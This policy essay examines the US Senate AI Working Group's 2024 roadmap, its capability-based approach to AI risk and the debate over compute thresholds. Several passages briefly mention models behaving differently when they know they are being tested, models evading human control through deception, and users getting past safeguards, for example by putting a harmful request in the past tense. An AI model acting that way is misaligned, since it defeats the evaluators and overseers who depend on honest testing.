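# The US Senate AI Working Group's May 2024 Roadmap and Its Approach to Frontier AI Rules

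## The Senate working group and its May 2024 roadmap

On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of four US senators, published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page set of recommendations on how the Senate should deal with AI. The senators called it a roadmap, and it has no legal force. They addressed it mainly to the Senate's committees, which draft most legislation. The roadmap covers subjects including research funding, jobs, election deepfakes, health care and weapons. In one short chapter, the senators discussed the dangers of advanced AI and suggested that committees consider rules based on what AI systems can do. They set no numerical threshold and drafted no rule, which some critics saw as a way to delay regulation.

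Chuck Schumer of New York led the group. As majority leader at the time, he had more influence than any other senator over what came to a vote. The other members were his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Heinrich was already co-chair of the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of interested senators that he had founded.

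### Why the senators worked outside the committees

Senators normally learn about a subject through committee hearings, where witnesses make short statements and members take turns asking questions. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, a June 2023 speech at a Washington research institute, Schumer argued that this would not work for AI. He said that Congress had decades of experience with health care and defense but almost none with AI, and that experts were not sure which questions lawmakers should ask. He argued that hearings that gave each member five minutes on any issue they chose would not produce good policy before the technology changed again. The working group later gave the further reason that AI does not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction.

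The group was meant to support the committees rather than replace them. In the same speech, Schumer called the committees the "key drivers" of the Senate's response and said he had asked their chairs to look for bipartisan work on AI. Heinrich's office said in *READ OUT*, its notice of the group's first forum, that the purpose was to help speed up the committee process.

The argument from speed has not held up especially well. Schumer promised to do years of work in months, but the roadmap came eleven months after his speech, and his aim had narrowed by then. In July 2023, he said that comprehensive legislation would take months, not years, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023). *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that by May 2024 he was saying the Senate would not wait for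 one plan covering everything, and that committees would move separate bills as each became ready.

### Three briefings and nine forums

The group began with lessons for its colleagues. In a letter of 6 June 2023, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) invited all senators to three closed briefings: one on the state of AI, one on where it was heading and how the United States could keep its lead, and a classified one on its use by the military, the intelligence agencies and foreign adversaries. The classified session took place on 11 July, with Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, among the officials who spoke. Schumer, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, then set the session on the future for 26 July, with speakers from Argonne National Laboratory, the National Science Foundation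 and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. (In the roadmap the senators describe the briefings as culminating in the classified one. It was in fact the second.)

The nine "AI Insight Forums" followed on six days between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The four senators moderated and hoped the guests would argue with each other. Before the first forum, Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that other senators could attend but could not make remarks or question the speakers. That day's guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google, as well as the heads of the AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild and several civil rights organizations. Later forums each covered one or two subjects, with guests who were less famous and more specialized.

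The working group said more than 150 experts took part. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests, and the roadmap's appendix lists roughly 170 different names, so the official figure is, if anything, low. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that over 70 of the 100 senators came to at least one forum.

The group closed the forums to the press and the public, which drew criticism from the start, as did the number of technology executives at the first one. Mike Capps, a software executive who took part in the seventh, told Lazzaro that the privacy helped because nobody was performing for television. It may well have improved the discussions, but outsiders know them only from the participants' written statements, what some participants told reporters, and the one-paragraph summary of each forum that the senators printed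 in the roadmap. This makes it hard to trace any particular recommendation to the exchange that produced it.

### The eighth forum

The eighth forum, held on the morning of 6 December 2023, matters most for rules on advanced AI. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, attended as a guest. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) gives the forum's title as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Five months later, the senators' roadmap listed the forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", without explaining the change. The change may not mean much, since the phrase "doomsday scenarios" still appears in the roadmap's introduction and in its summary of the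 forum.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, divided the session into an hour on long-term risks, led by him and Young, and an hour on possible solutions, led by Rounds and Heinrich. He then asked each guest for a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their estimates of the chance that AI as capable as people would end in catastrophe and the chance that it would turn out well. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reported that the guests had thirty seconds each.

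Seventeen people took part, and the senators had plainly tried to mix them:

- From universities came Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, computer scientists who had both signed a public call that March for a pause in training the most powerful models, together with Renée Cummings of Virginia and Alexander Titus of Southern California.
- AI developers sent Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness. Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics and Vijay Balasubramaniyan of the voice-security company Pindrop also came.
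- Two guests were investors: Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of AI Fund.
- The remaining seven worked in research, policy, labor or advocacy. Besides Bourgon they were Janet Haven of Data & Society, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute and Okezue Bell of Fidutam.

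Apart from the four hosts, Miller recorded only two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, as attending any part of the session, compared with five at the national security forum the same day.

### What the roadmap contains

The recommendations fill pages 5 to 20, in eight chapters. A list of participants and the forum summaries take up most of what remains.

| Chapter | Pages | Main subjects |
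|---|---|---|
| Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | 5–9 | Research money, chips, shared computing for researchers, small businesses |
| AI and the Workforce | 9–10 | Retraining, consultation of workers, high-skilled immigration |
| High Impact Uses of AI | 11–13 | Gaps in existing law, finance, housing, health care, protection of children |
| Elections and Democracy | 14 | Watermarks and other marks of origin on AI-made election content |
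| Privacy and Liability | 14 | A federal privacy law, responsibility for harm |
| Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | 15–16 | Disclosure of AI use, training data, voice and likeness |
| Safeguarding Against AI Risks | 16–17 | Testing, rules based on capability |
| National Security | 18–20 | Military talent, export controls, bioweapons, classified information |

The chapter on risk (pages 16–17) takes up less than two of the sixteen pages of recommendations, while the chapter on innovation takes up more than four. Unlike the risk chapter, the innovation chapter also names bills for the Senate to take up, such as the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing resources.

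The senators were somewhat more interested in severe risks than page counts suggest. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they asked for funding for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and for model evaluation tools at the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile. In the national security chapter, they asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. Even counting these requests, risk from advanced AI is a minor theme in a document mostly about investment and everyday uses.

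In its most definite recommendation, the working group urged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to reach at least $32 billion a year in spending on non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert panel that reported to Congress and the president in 2021. According to the roadmap's summary of the second forum, every participant agreed that spending should at least match the commission's schedule: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and each year after.

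In his floor speech, Schumer described this as a $32 billion surge in emergency funding, but the senators wanted Congress to reach the annual level through its regular budget process and to use emergency appropriations to fill the gap until it did. They also supported including defense AI spending in any emergency package, without giving a figure. The roadmap itself could not appropriate any of this money.

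### Its legal status

Congress has many groups like this one. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which does nonpartisan research for lawmakers, counted 854 caucuses, working groups and task forces in the 2017–2019 Congress and treated them as informal organizations, separate from the committees. A working group can study a subject and recommend action, but it cannot send a bill to the Senate floor.

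The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path to a law, which is much longer. A member introduces a bill, and the Senate normally refers it to the committee with jurisdiction over its main subject. The chair decides whether the committee will consider the bill. If so, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. A committee report often accompanies the bill at that point, explaining its provisions and estimating its cost. On the floor, supporters frequently need 60 votes to end debate. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

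The roadmap belongs to none of these stages. It is neither a bill nor a committee report, and no committee had to respond to it. Its typical verbs are "encourages", "supports" and "consider". The Senate can place a bill directly on its calendar without sending it to committee, so legislation based on the roadmap could have bypassed the committees. But Schumer said on the day of release, "It's the committees that do the legislating." FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap* reported that he told a press conference the group had never meant to supplant the committees' work. Soon afterwards he called the committ
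chairs together and urged them to move AI bills forward.

### Frontier models, compute and capability

The senators asked committees to agree on definitions of key terms but left most of those terms undefined. Readers need to know a few of them to follow the argument over how to regulate advanced AI.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry. As the technology improves, a model at the frontier in 2023 may be unremarkable two years later.

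Developers train such a model by having computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the form computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP per second is a different measure, which describes how fast a chip performs these operations.

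A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it has abilities that could cause serious harm. Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, the sort of question evaluators try to answer. They might give the model laboratory problems and have biologists grade its answers. To assess a different danger, they might check whether it can break into a computer set up for the test.

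Lawmakers can use any of these ideas, or others, to decide which AI a rule covers. The roadmap's risk chapter includes three approaches, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose a company trains a large model and a hospital then uses it to decide which patients to see first.

- Under a rule based on technical size, the company has duties if the model's training compute, or its number of parameters, exceeds a set figure. It makes no difference what the model can do or who uses it.
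- Under a rule based on use, the duties arise because sorting patients is a sensitive task. A much smaller model doing the same job would fall under the same rule, and the large model might escape it entirely if people used it only to draft advertisements.
- Under a rule based on capability, the duties arise if tests show that the model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon, even if no hospital or anyone else has yet put it to use.

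The approaches also differ in when a regulator can apply them. A company can estimate training compute before it starts training. It can test capabilities only once it has a model, and it may not know of a use until a customer finds it.

The working group favored rules based on capability in the risk chapter but kept a use-based approach in the chapter on high-impact uses, where the senators suggested case-by-case requirements for risky applications if existing law falls short. In the risk chapter they wrote only of "AI systems" and "AI models", never using the word "frontier". That word appears two pages later, under national security, where they asked agencies and developers to stop "frontier AI models" from leaking classified information. A rule tied to dangerous abilities would probably apply to the most capable models first, but the senators' wording does not limit it to them.

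## A risk regime based on what AI systems can do

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group began its risk chapter by encouraging AI companies to test their systems in detail for potential harms and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards". Compliance was voluntary, and few such standards probably existed, since a few lines later the senators asked committees to support work on developing them.

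After mentioning approaches based on technical size and on use, the working group encouraged committees to look at a "resilient risk regime" built around what AI systems can do. The group did not define "resilient", but it went on to say that the regime should draw on the latest research into AI capabilities and allow regular updates. It probably meant rules that would still work as the technology changed.

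The senators also wanted the regime to protect proprietary information and to allow continued AI innovation in the United States. Protecting company secrets can hinder testing, because an outside evaluator may need an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and details of how the developer trained it. Compromises are possible. Under its current policy, for example, Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports and, in certain circumstances, must give outside reviewers a fuller version. The innovation requirement is harder to apply, because any rule that stops a release restricts some innovation, and the senators did not tell committees how to weigh the risk of a release against the lost innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* noted that the senators called for neither a new AI agency nor a general licensing system.

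### What the senators asked committees to work on

Most of the chapter's detail concerns testing. The senators wanted standard methods and named red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), isolated test environments, commercial auditing standards, security standards and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). They suggested federal procurement as one way to support this work. The government could, for instance, buy only from developers whose models had passed a standard test.

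The senators also asked for a framework specifying when the law should require a model to be evaluated before deployment. This is difficult because, if the requirement depends on what a model can do, nobody knows whether it applies until someone has tested the model. A statute would need some earlier sign of the model's likely abilities, and the senators suggested that committees explore proxy metrics where tests are inadequate.

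The working group asked committees to investigate how the policy questions differ between closed models, which a company keeps under its own control, and fully open ones, whose parameters anyone can download. It did not favor either approach. It also suggested research on managing risks and a possible center for companies and the government to share information about those risks.

The senators were fairly tentative about the regime. They wrote that it should cover short-, medium- and long-term risks, that both models and tests would improve, and that "we may discover better risk-management regimes or mechanisms" as understanding grew.

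### AGI, export controls and secrecy

Three passages in the national security chapter raise the problem of deciding when an AI system is too capable. One concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The senators wrote that there was no widespread agreement on its definition or on the threshold for achieving it. They asked committees to define it better with experts' help, assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and base a policy on that analysis.

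The senators also requested a framework for deciding "when, or if" to place export controls on powerful AI systems. They based their proposal for classifying the most dangerous systems on the Department of Energy's handling of Restricted Data, a legal category for nuclear weapons information that is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Classification would be a far heavier consequence than anything in the risk chapter, since no company could sell a classified model to the public. The senators did not specify how powerful such a system would have to be.

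### Where the idea was already in use

Two guests at the eighth forum had described company policies that took this approach. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) explained the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic had adopted that September as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company modeled them loosely on the government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. A model with more potential for catastrophe needs stronger safeguards and stricter demonstrations of safety. If the models' capabilities outpaced Anthropic's safeguards, the policy implied that the company would temporarily pause training more powerful ones. Kaplan called such policies a "prototype and test case" for possible regulation.

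OpenAI was still developing its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, listed four areas in which his team would track risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the ability of models to act autonomously. A separate effort would look for "unknown unknowns". The company would set thresholds that triggered changes in its security, development and deployment. (It later took persuasion out of the framework, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained.)

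Young described the risks in similar terms that day. He told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that he wanted "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels", according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. The senators' regime closely resembles the two company policies, although the risk chapter credits neither. Both companies had an interest in rules similar to what they were already doing.

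Both policies remain in use in 2026, though both have changed substantially. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework for more capable models.

### A worked example

A committee would have to settle at least five questions the roadmap leaves open before it could turn the senators' idea into a statute covering, for example, a developer that has trained a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

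- The ability. Helping a complete novice is different from helping a trained biologist, and copying a known virus is different from designing a new one. OpenAI distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open up new ones. Anthropic revised its own threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as recently as May 2026.
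- The test. Evaluators can put written questions to the model, have volunteers draft a plan with its help, or watch volunteers work in a laboratory. OpenAI's 2025 framework is little help here. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis, pointed out that the company set thresholds and responses without giving details of the tests.
- The score. Many studies report "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for its Claude Sonnet 4. A legal limit of 2 would separate those models neatly, but it is hard to see why danger should begin at 2. The law would also have to fix the comparison. Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, compared it with another company's model, Kimi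 K3, to judge how much risk its release would add.
- The tester. This could be the developer, a government body or a paid auditor. Reflection ran the Beam trial itself. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) it acknowledged that the trial was small, not statistically significant and without laboratory work, yet it concluded that neither model offers novices material help. So small a trial cannot establish that, and a regulator would probably want a tester with no stake in the answer.
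- The consequence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and Critical capability requires safeguards during development too. A group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards to use. A statute could require similar safeguards, delay the release, make the developer notify the government, or impose fines.

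### The argument for the approach

The senators did not explain at any length why they preferred capability as the basis for rules. The argument seems to need three premises:

1. The danger of an AI system follows from what it can do.
2. Someone can measure what it can do before release.
3. Rules can keep pace with the science of measurement.

If these premises hold, a capability rule would cover dangerous systems, including those that haven't yet been used to cause harm, and exempt harmless ones. Each premise is open to serious doubt, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much better than what the senators had.

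### Whether danger follows from ability

A model can have a dangerous ability and never cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment allows the feared result. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. A very capable model with good filters may be safer than a weaker one without any.

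A defender of the senators' approach can accept all this and use ability only as the trigger for a duty to have adequate safeguards, which is roughly how the company policies work. Ability still matters because safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of users getting around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models despite the safeguards. With an open model, users can often remove the safeguards altogether, so any such rule should also cover the release choices that the senators wanted committees to investigate.

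A weaker version of the premise therefore holds. This kind of catastrophe requires some dangerous ability, but the ability does not make it likely. The premise also applies to only some harms. A mediocre model can sort hospital patients unfairly, for example, and the senators left that kind of problem to rules based on how AI is used.

### Whether anyone can measure ability before release

This premise has the most evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current methods do not reliably assess what models can do, and that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict real-world behavior. The gap can be wide in biology, where two studies published in February 2026 on whether AI helps novices had very different results.

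Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores, the novices with AI beat the experts.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The tasks together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and the researchers estimated afterwards that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4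 times as likely, though their range of uncertainty included no effect.

A regulator might have blocked the release of these models if it had seen only the computer study, but allowed it if it had seen only the laboratory study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, which would explain why the results differ. But the laboratory study is less reassuring than it first appears, because it recorded only nine successes in total. Its main result is compatible with AI users succeeding at a quarter of the other group's rate or at more than two and a half times that rate.

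Later work has weakened the reassurance further. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They report that 2026 models give the right advice in cases where the earlier ones failed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

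Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so a trial with novices may understate what a more skilled user could do with the same model. Anthropic's public history of its policy (2026) records that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

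Models can gain other abilities after release, when users connect them to new software tools, combine them with other models, or, if they are open, train them further. Testing before deployment cannot cover all of these changes, so a statute would need to require repeat testing, which the senators did not mention. If a later test finds a problem, the developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one.

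The most practical answer is to adopt safeguards while the risk is still uncertain. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It says it adopted the relevant safeguards anyway in such cases. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

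The Astra case is good evidence that testing before release can work, since it took less than four weeks to get from doubt to a finding. Cybersecurity is faster to test than biology, though, because evaluators can do most of the testing on computers, whereas laboratory trials in biology take months. There is also a legal difficulty. A company can hold back its own product because it cannot rule out a danger, but a regulator could block the product on that ground only if Congress had put the burden of proof on the developer. The senators did not address who should bear that burden.

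### Whether rules can keep pace

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ended in August 2025, and they published the results the following February. Anthropic has complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Its own rules have also changed quickly, with five versions taking effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, far faster than Congress could amend a statute. One revision clarified a threshold about AI "doubling the rate of progress", which readers could take to mean either faster growth in AI's abilities or more productive researchers.

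Congress could specify in law which abilities trigger which duties and let an agency revise the tests and scores used to measure those abilities, as it often does for technical subjects. It could also require each developer to write and publish its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Letting developers write their own policies keeps the rules current, but it also lets the regulated company decide when to loosen them. The senators asked for "regular updates" but did not say who should make them.

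A threshold can also depend on a forecast. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. In November the company determined that it had met a later version of that threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock market filing in which the company explained that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, because one statement concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. A statute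 that relied on test scores would not have captured this determination, while one that let officials act on forecasts would give them far more discretion than the senators discussed.

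## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Training compute is the best-known early sign of what a model will be able to do, because models have generally become more capable as training compute has grown. The senators did not write that they accepted compute as a stopgap until capability tests improved, though the roadmap is commonly read that way and they may have meant it.

### What the senators wrote about computation

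On page 16 of the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed the kinds of risk regime that people had proposed, "from focusing on technical specifications such as the amount of computation" or the number of parameters to classifying systems by use. In the same sentence, the group favored a regime based on capabilities, but it did not say what was wrong with the others.

In a separate recommendation on page 17, the Roadmap encourages committees to "explore proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" when testing cannot measure capabilities directly.

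Nothing connects the two passages. A committee could follow both and still choose a proxy other than training compute, such as the cost of training, the amount of training data, or the scores of the developer's previous model. The senators asked committees only to explore such metrics and gave no number for any of them.

The stopgap reading has some support. By May 2024 governments were using compute as their proxy for capability, and the main American example was an interim measure in almost the sense the senators described. But the senators had just named computation as one possible basis for rules and then favored another. The roadmap is compatible with a compute threshold but does not recommend one.

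### The three numbers available in May 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-team tests (Federal Register, 2023). It did not require them to get permission to train or release models.

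The order defined these models largely by their abilities. It covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so, even if they had safeguards. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

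Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought the same amount of compute was more dangerous in some fields than in others.

When the roadmap came out, the European Union's AI Act was six days from final approval by the member states. Under *Article 51*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

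The EU number is therefore explicitly a proxy for capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's parameters, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes the figure as an initial threshold that regulators should supplement with capability benchmarks and adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

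The third number came from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, who wrote to the working group's leaders in April 2024 to propose federal oversight of the most advanced models. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, gives no threshold, but the proposal itself does, and AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces its full text. The senators took the figure of 10^26 operations from Biden's order and added the condition that a model be either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

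| | Compute line | Other provisions on coverage | Main consequence | Status on 15 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Commerce could replace the line | Reports to the government | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Commission could designate models below the line | Evaluation and risk reduction | Awaiting final approval |
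| Romney framework | 10^26 operations | Model also had to be general-purpose or meant for a sensitive field | License before release | Proposal |

The Romney framework used the same compute threshold as the executive order but attached much stricter requirements to it. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training and obtain a license before release. The working group had this proposal for a month before it published the roadmap, but the roadmap's recommendations on AI risk include neither the threshold nor the licensing system.

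### A worked example

Engineers often estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

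Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released two months after the roadmap, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's model used nearly four times the EU's compute threshold but only 38% of the American one. It would have been presumed risky in Europe but exempt from the executive order's compute-based reporting. Meta would have needed to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

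The formula needs care with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 37 billion figure, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds and less than a tenth of the figure for Llama, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. The senators mentioned computation and parameter count together as technical specifications, but rules based on the two can give opposite results.

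### Ng's comparison with horsepower

Andrew Ng, the AI Fund investor and computer scientist, had attacked the executive order's approach at the eighth forum. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) compared regulating large AI models to regulating powerful electric motors. He accepted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but argued that either can run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory and that governments regulate the weapons rather than the motors. Similarly, he argued, both small and large models can give bad medical advice or spread disinformation.

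Ng wanted rules for applications, with stricter requirements for those that reach more people. A chatbot with 100 million users would face more requirements than a research project with 100 users. He compared this to workplace safety law, which is stricter for large employers.

The comparison with motors works well for bad medical advice but less well for biological weapons. A model might contribute expertise to a laboratory, which a motor does not, and larger training runs have tended to produce models with more expertise. Ng's alternative, the number of users, is also a proxy. It is sensible for disinformation, but a single user could be enough for a biological attack, and nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have.

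Much of the disagreement is about how likely catastrophe is. Ng thought people greatly exaggerated such risks. In a calculation he called hypothetical, he multiplied three small probabilities and got a one in ten million chance that an AI takeover would cause human extinction within a century. Anyone who accepts estimates this low for this and the other catastrophic risks has little reason to want a filter for dangerous models, compute-based or otherwise.

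### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defended the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, while agreeing that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They argued that regulators should use it only as an initial filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny, and that other evidence, including capability evaluations, should then determine what precautions the developer must take.

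They gave several reasons for choosing compute. It correlates with capability, and developers can calculate it before training begins. Outsiders can partly check it, for instance through records from cloud providers. Developers who reduce it to avoid a rule usually end up with a weaker model. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. For example, if an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour.

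The timing of a threshold test matters most for the senators' proposal, the Romney framework. Bourgon's organization, MIRI (2024), commented on the framework two days after the roadmap's release. It wrote that capability thresholds should ideally replace compute thresholds, but that nobody could know a model's capabilities until after training. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the EU AI Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, so a developer should know in advance that a model will cross a compute threshold.

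This answers most of Ng's objection that size is a bad measure of risk. A bad measure can still be a useful filter if it catches most of the dangerous models and its false alarms do little harm. A false alarm meant some extra reporting under the executive order, but it could have meant waiting for a license under the Romney framework. Making a developer wait for a license needs a better justification than the number of operations used in training.

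### Why the proxy has weakened

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, questioned whether compute works even as a filter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers had not justified the numbers they chose. For example, she noted that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Falcon 180B.

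By the 6 × N × D formula, Falcon used only about five times as much training compute as Meta's smaller model, despite having over 22 times as many parameters, because Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta's model on about 15 trillion. The example is therefore stronger evidence against parameter thresholds than against compute thresholds. Still, a measure that ranks two models in the wrong order by a factor of five is a poor filter for models near the threshold.

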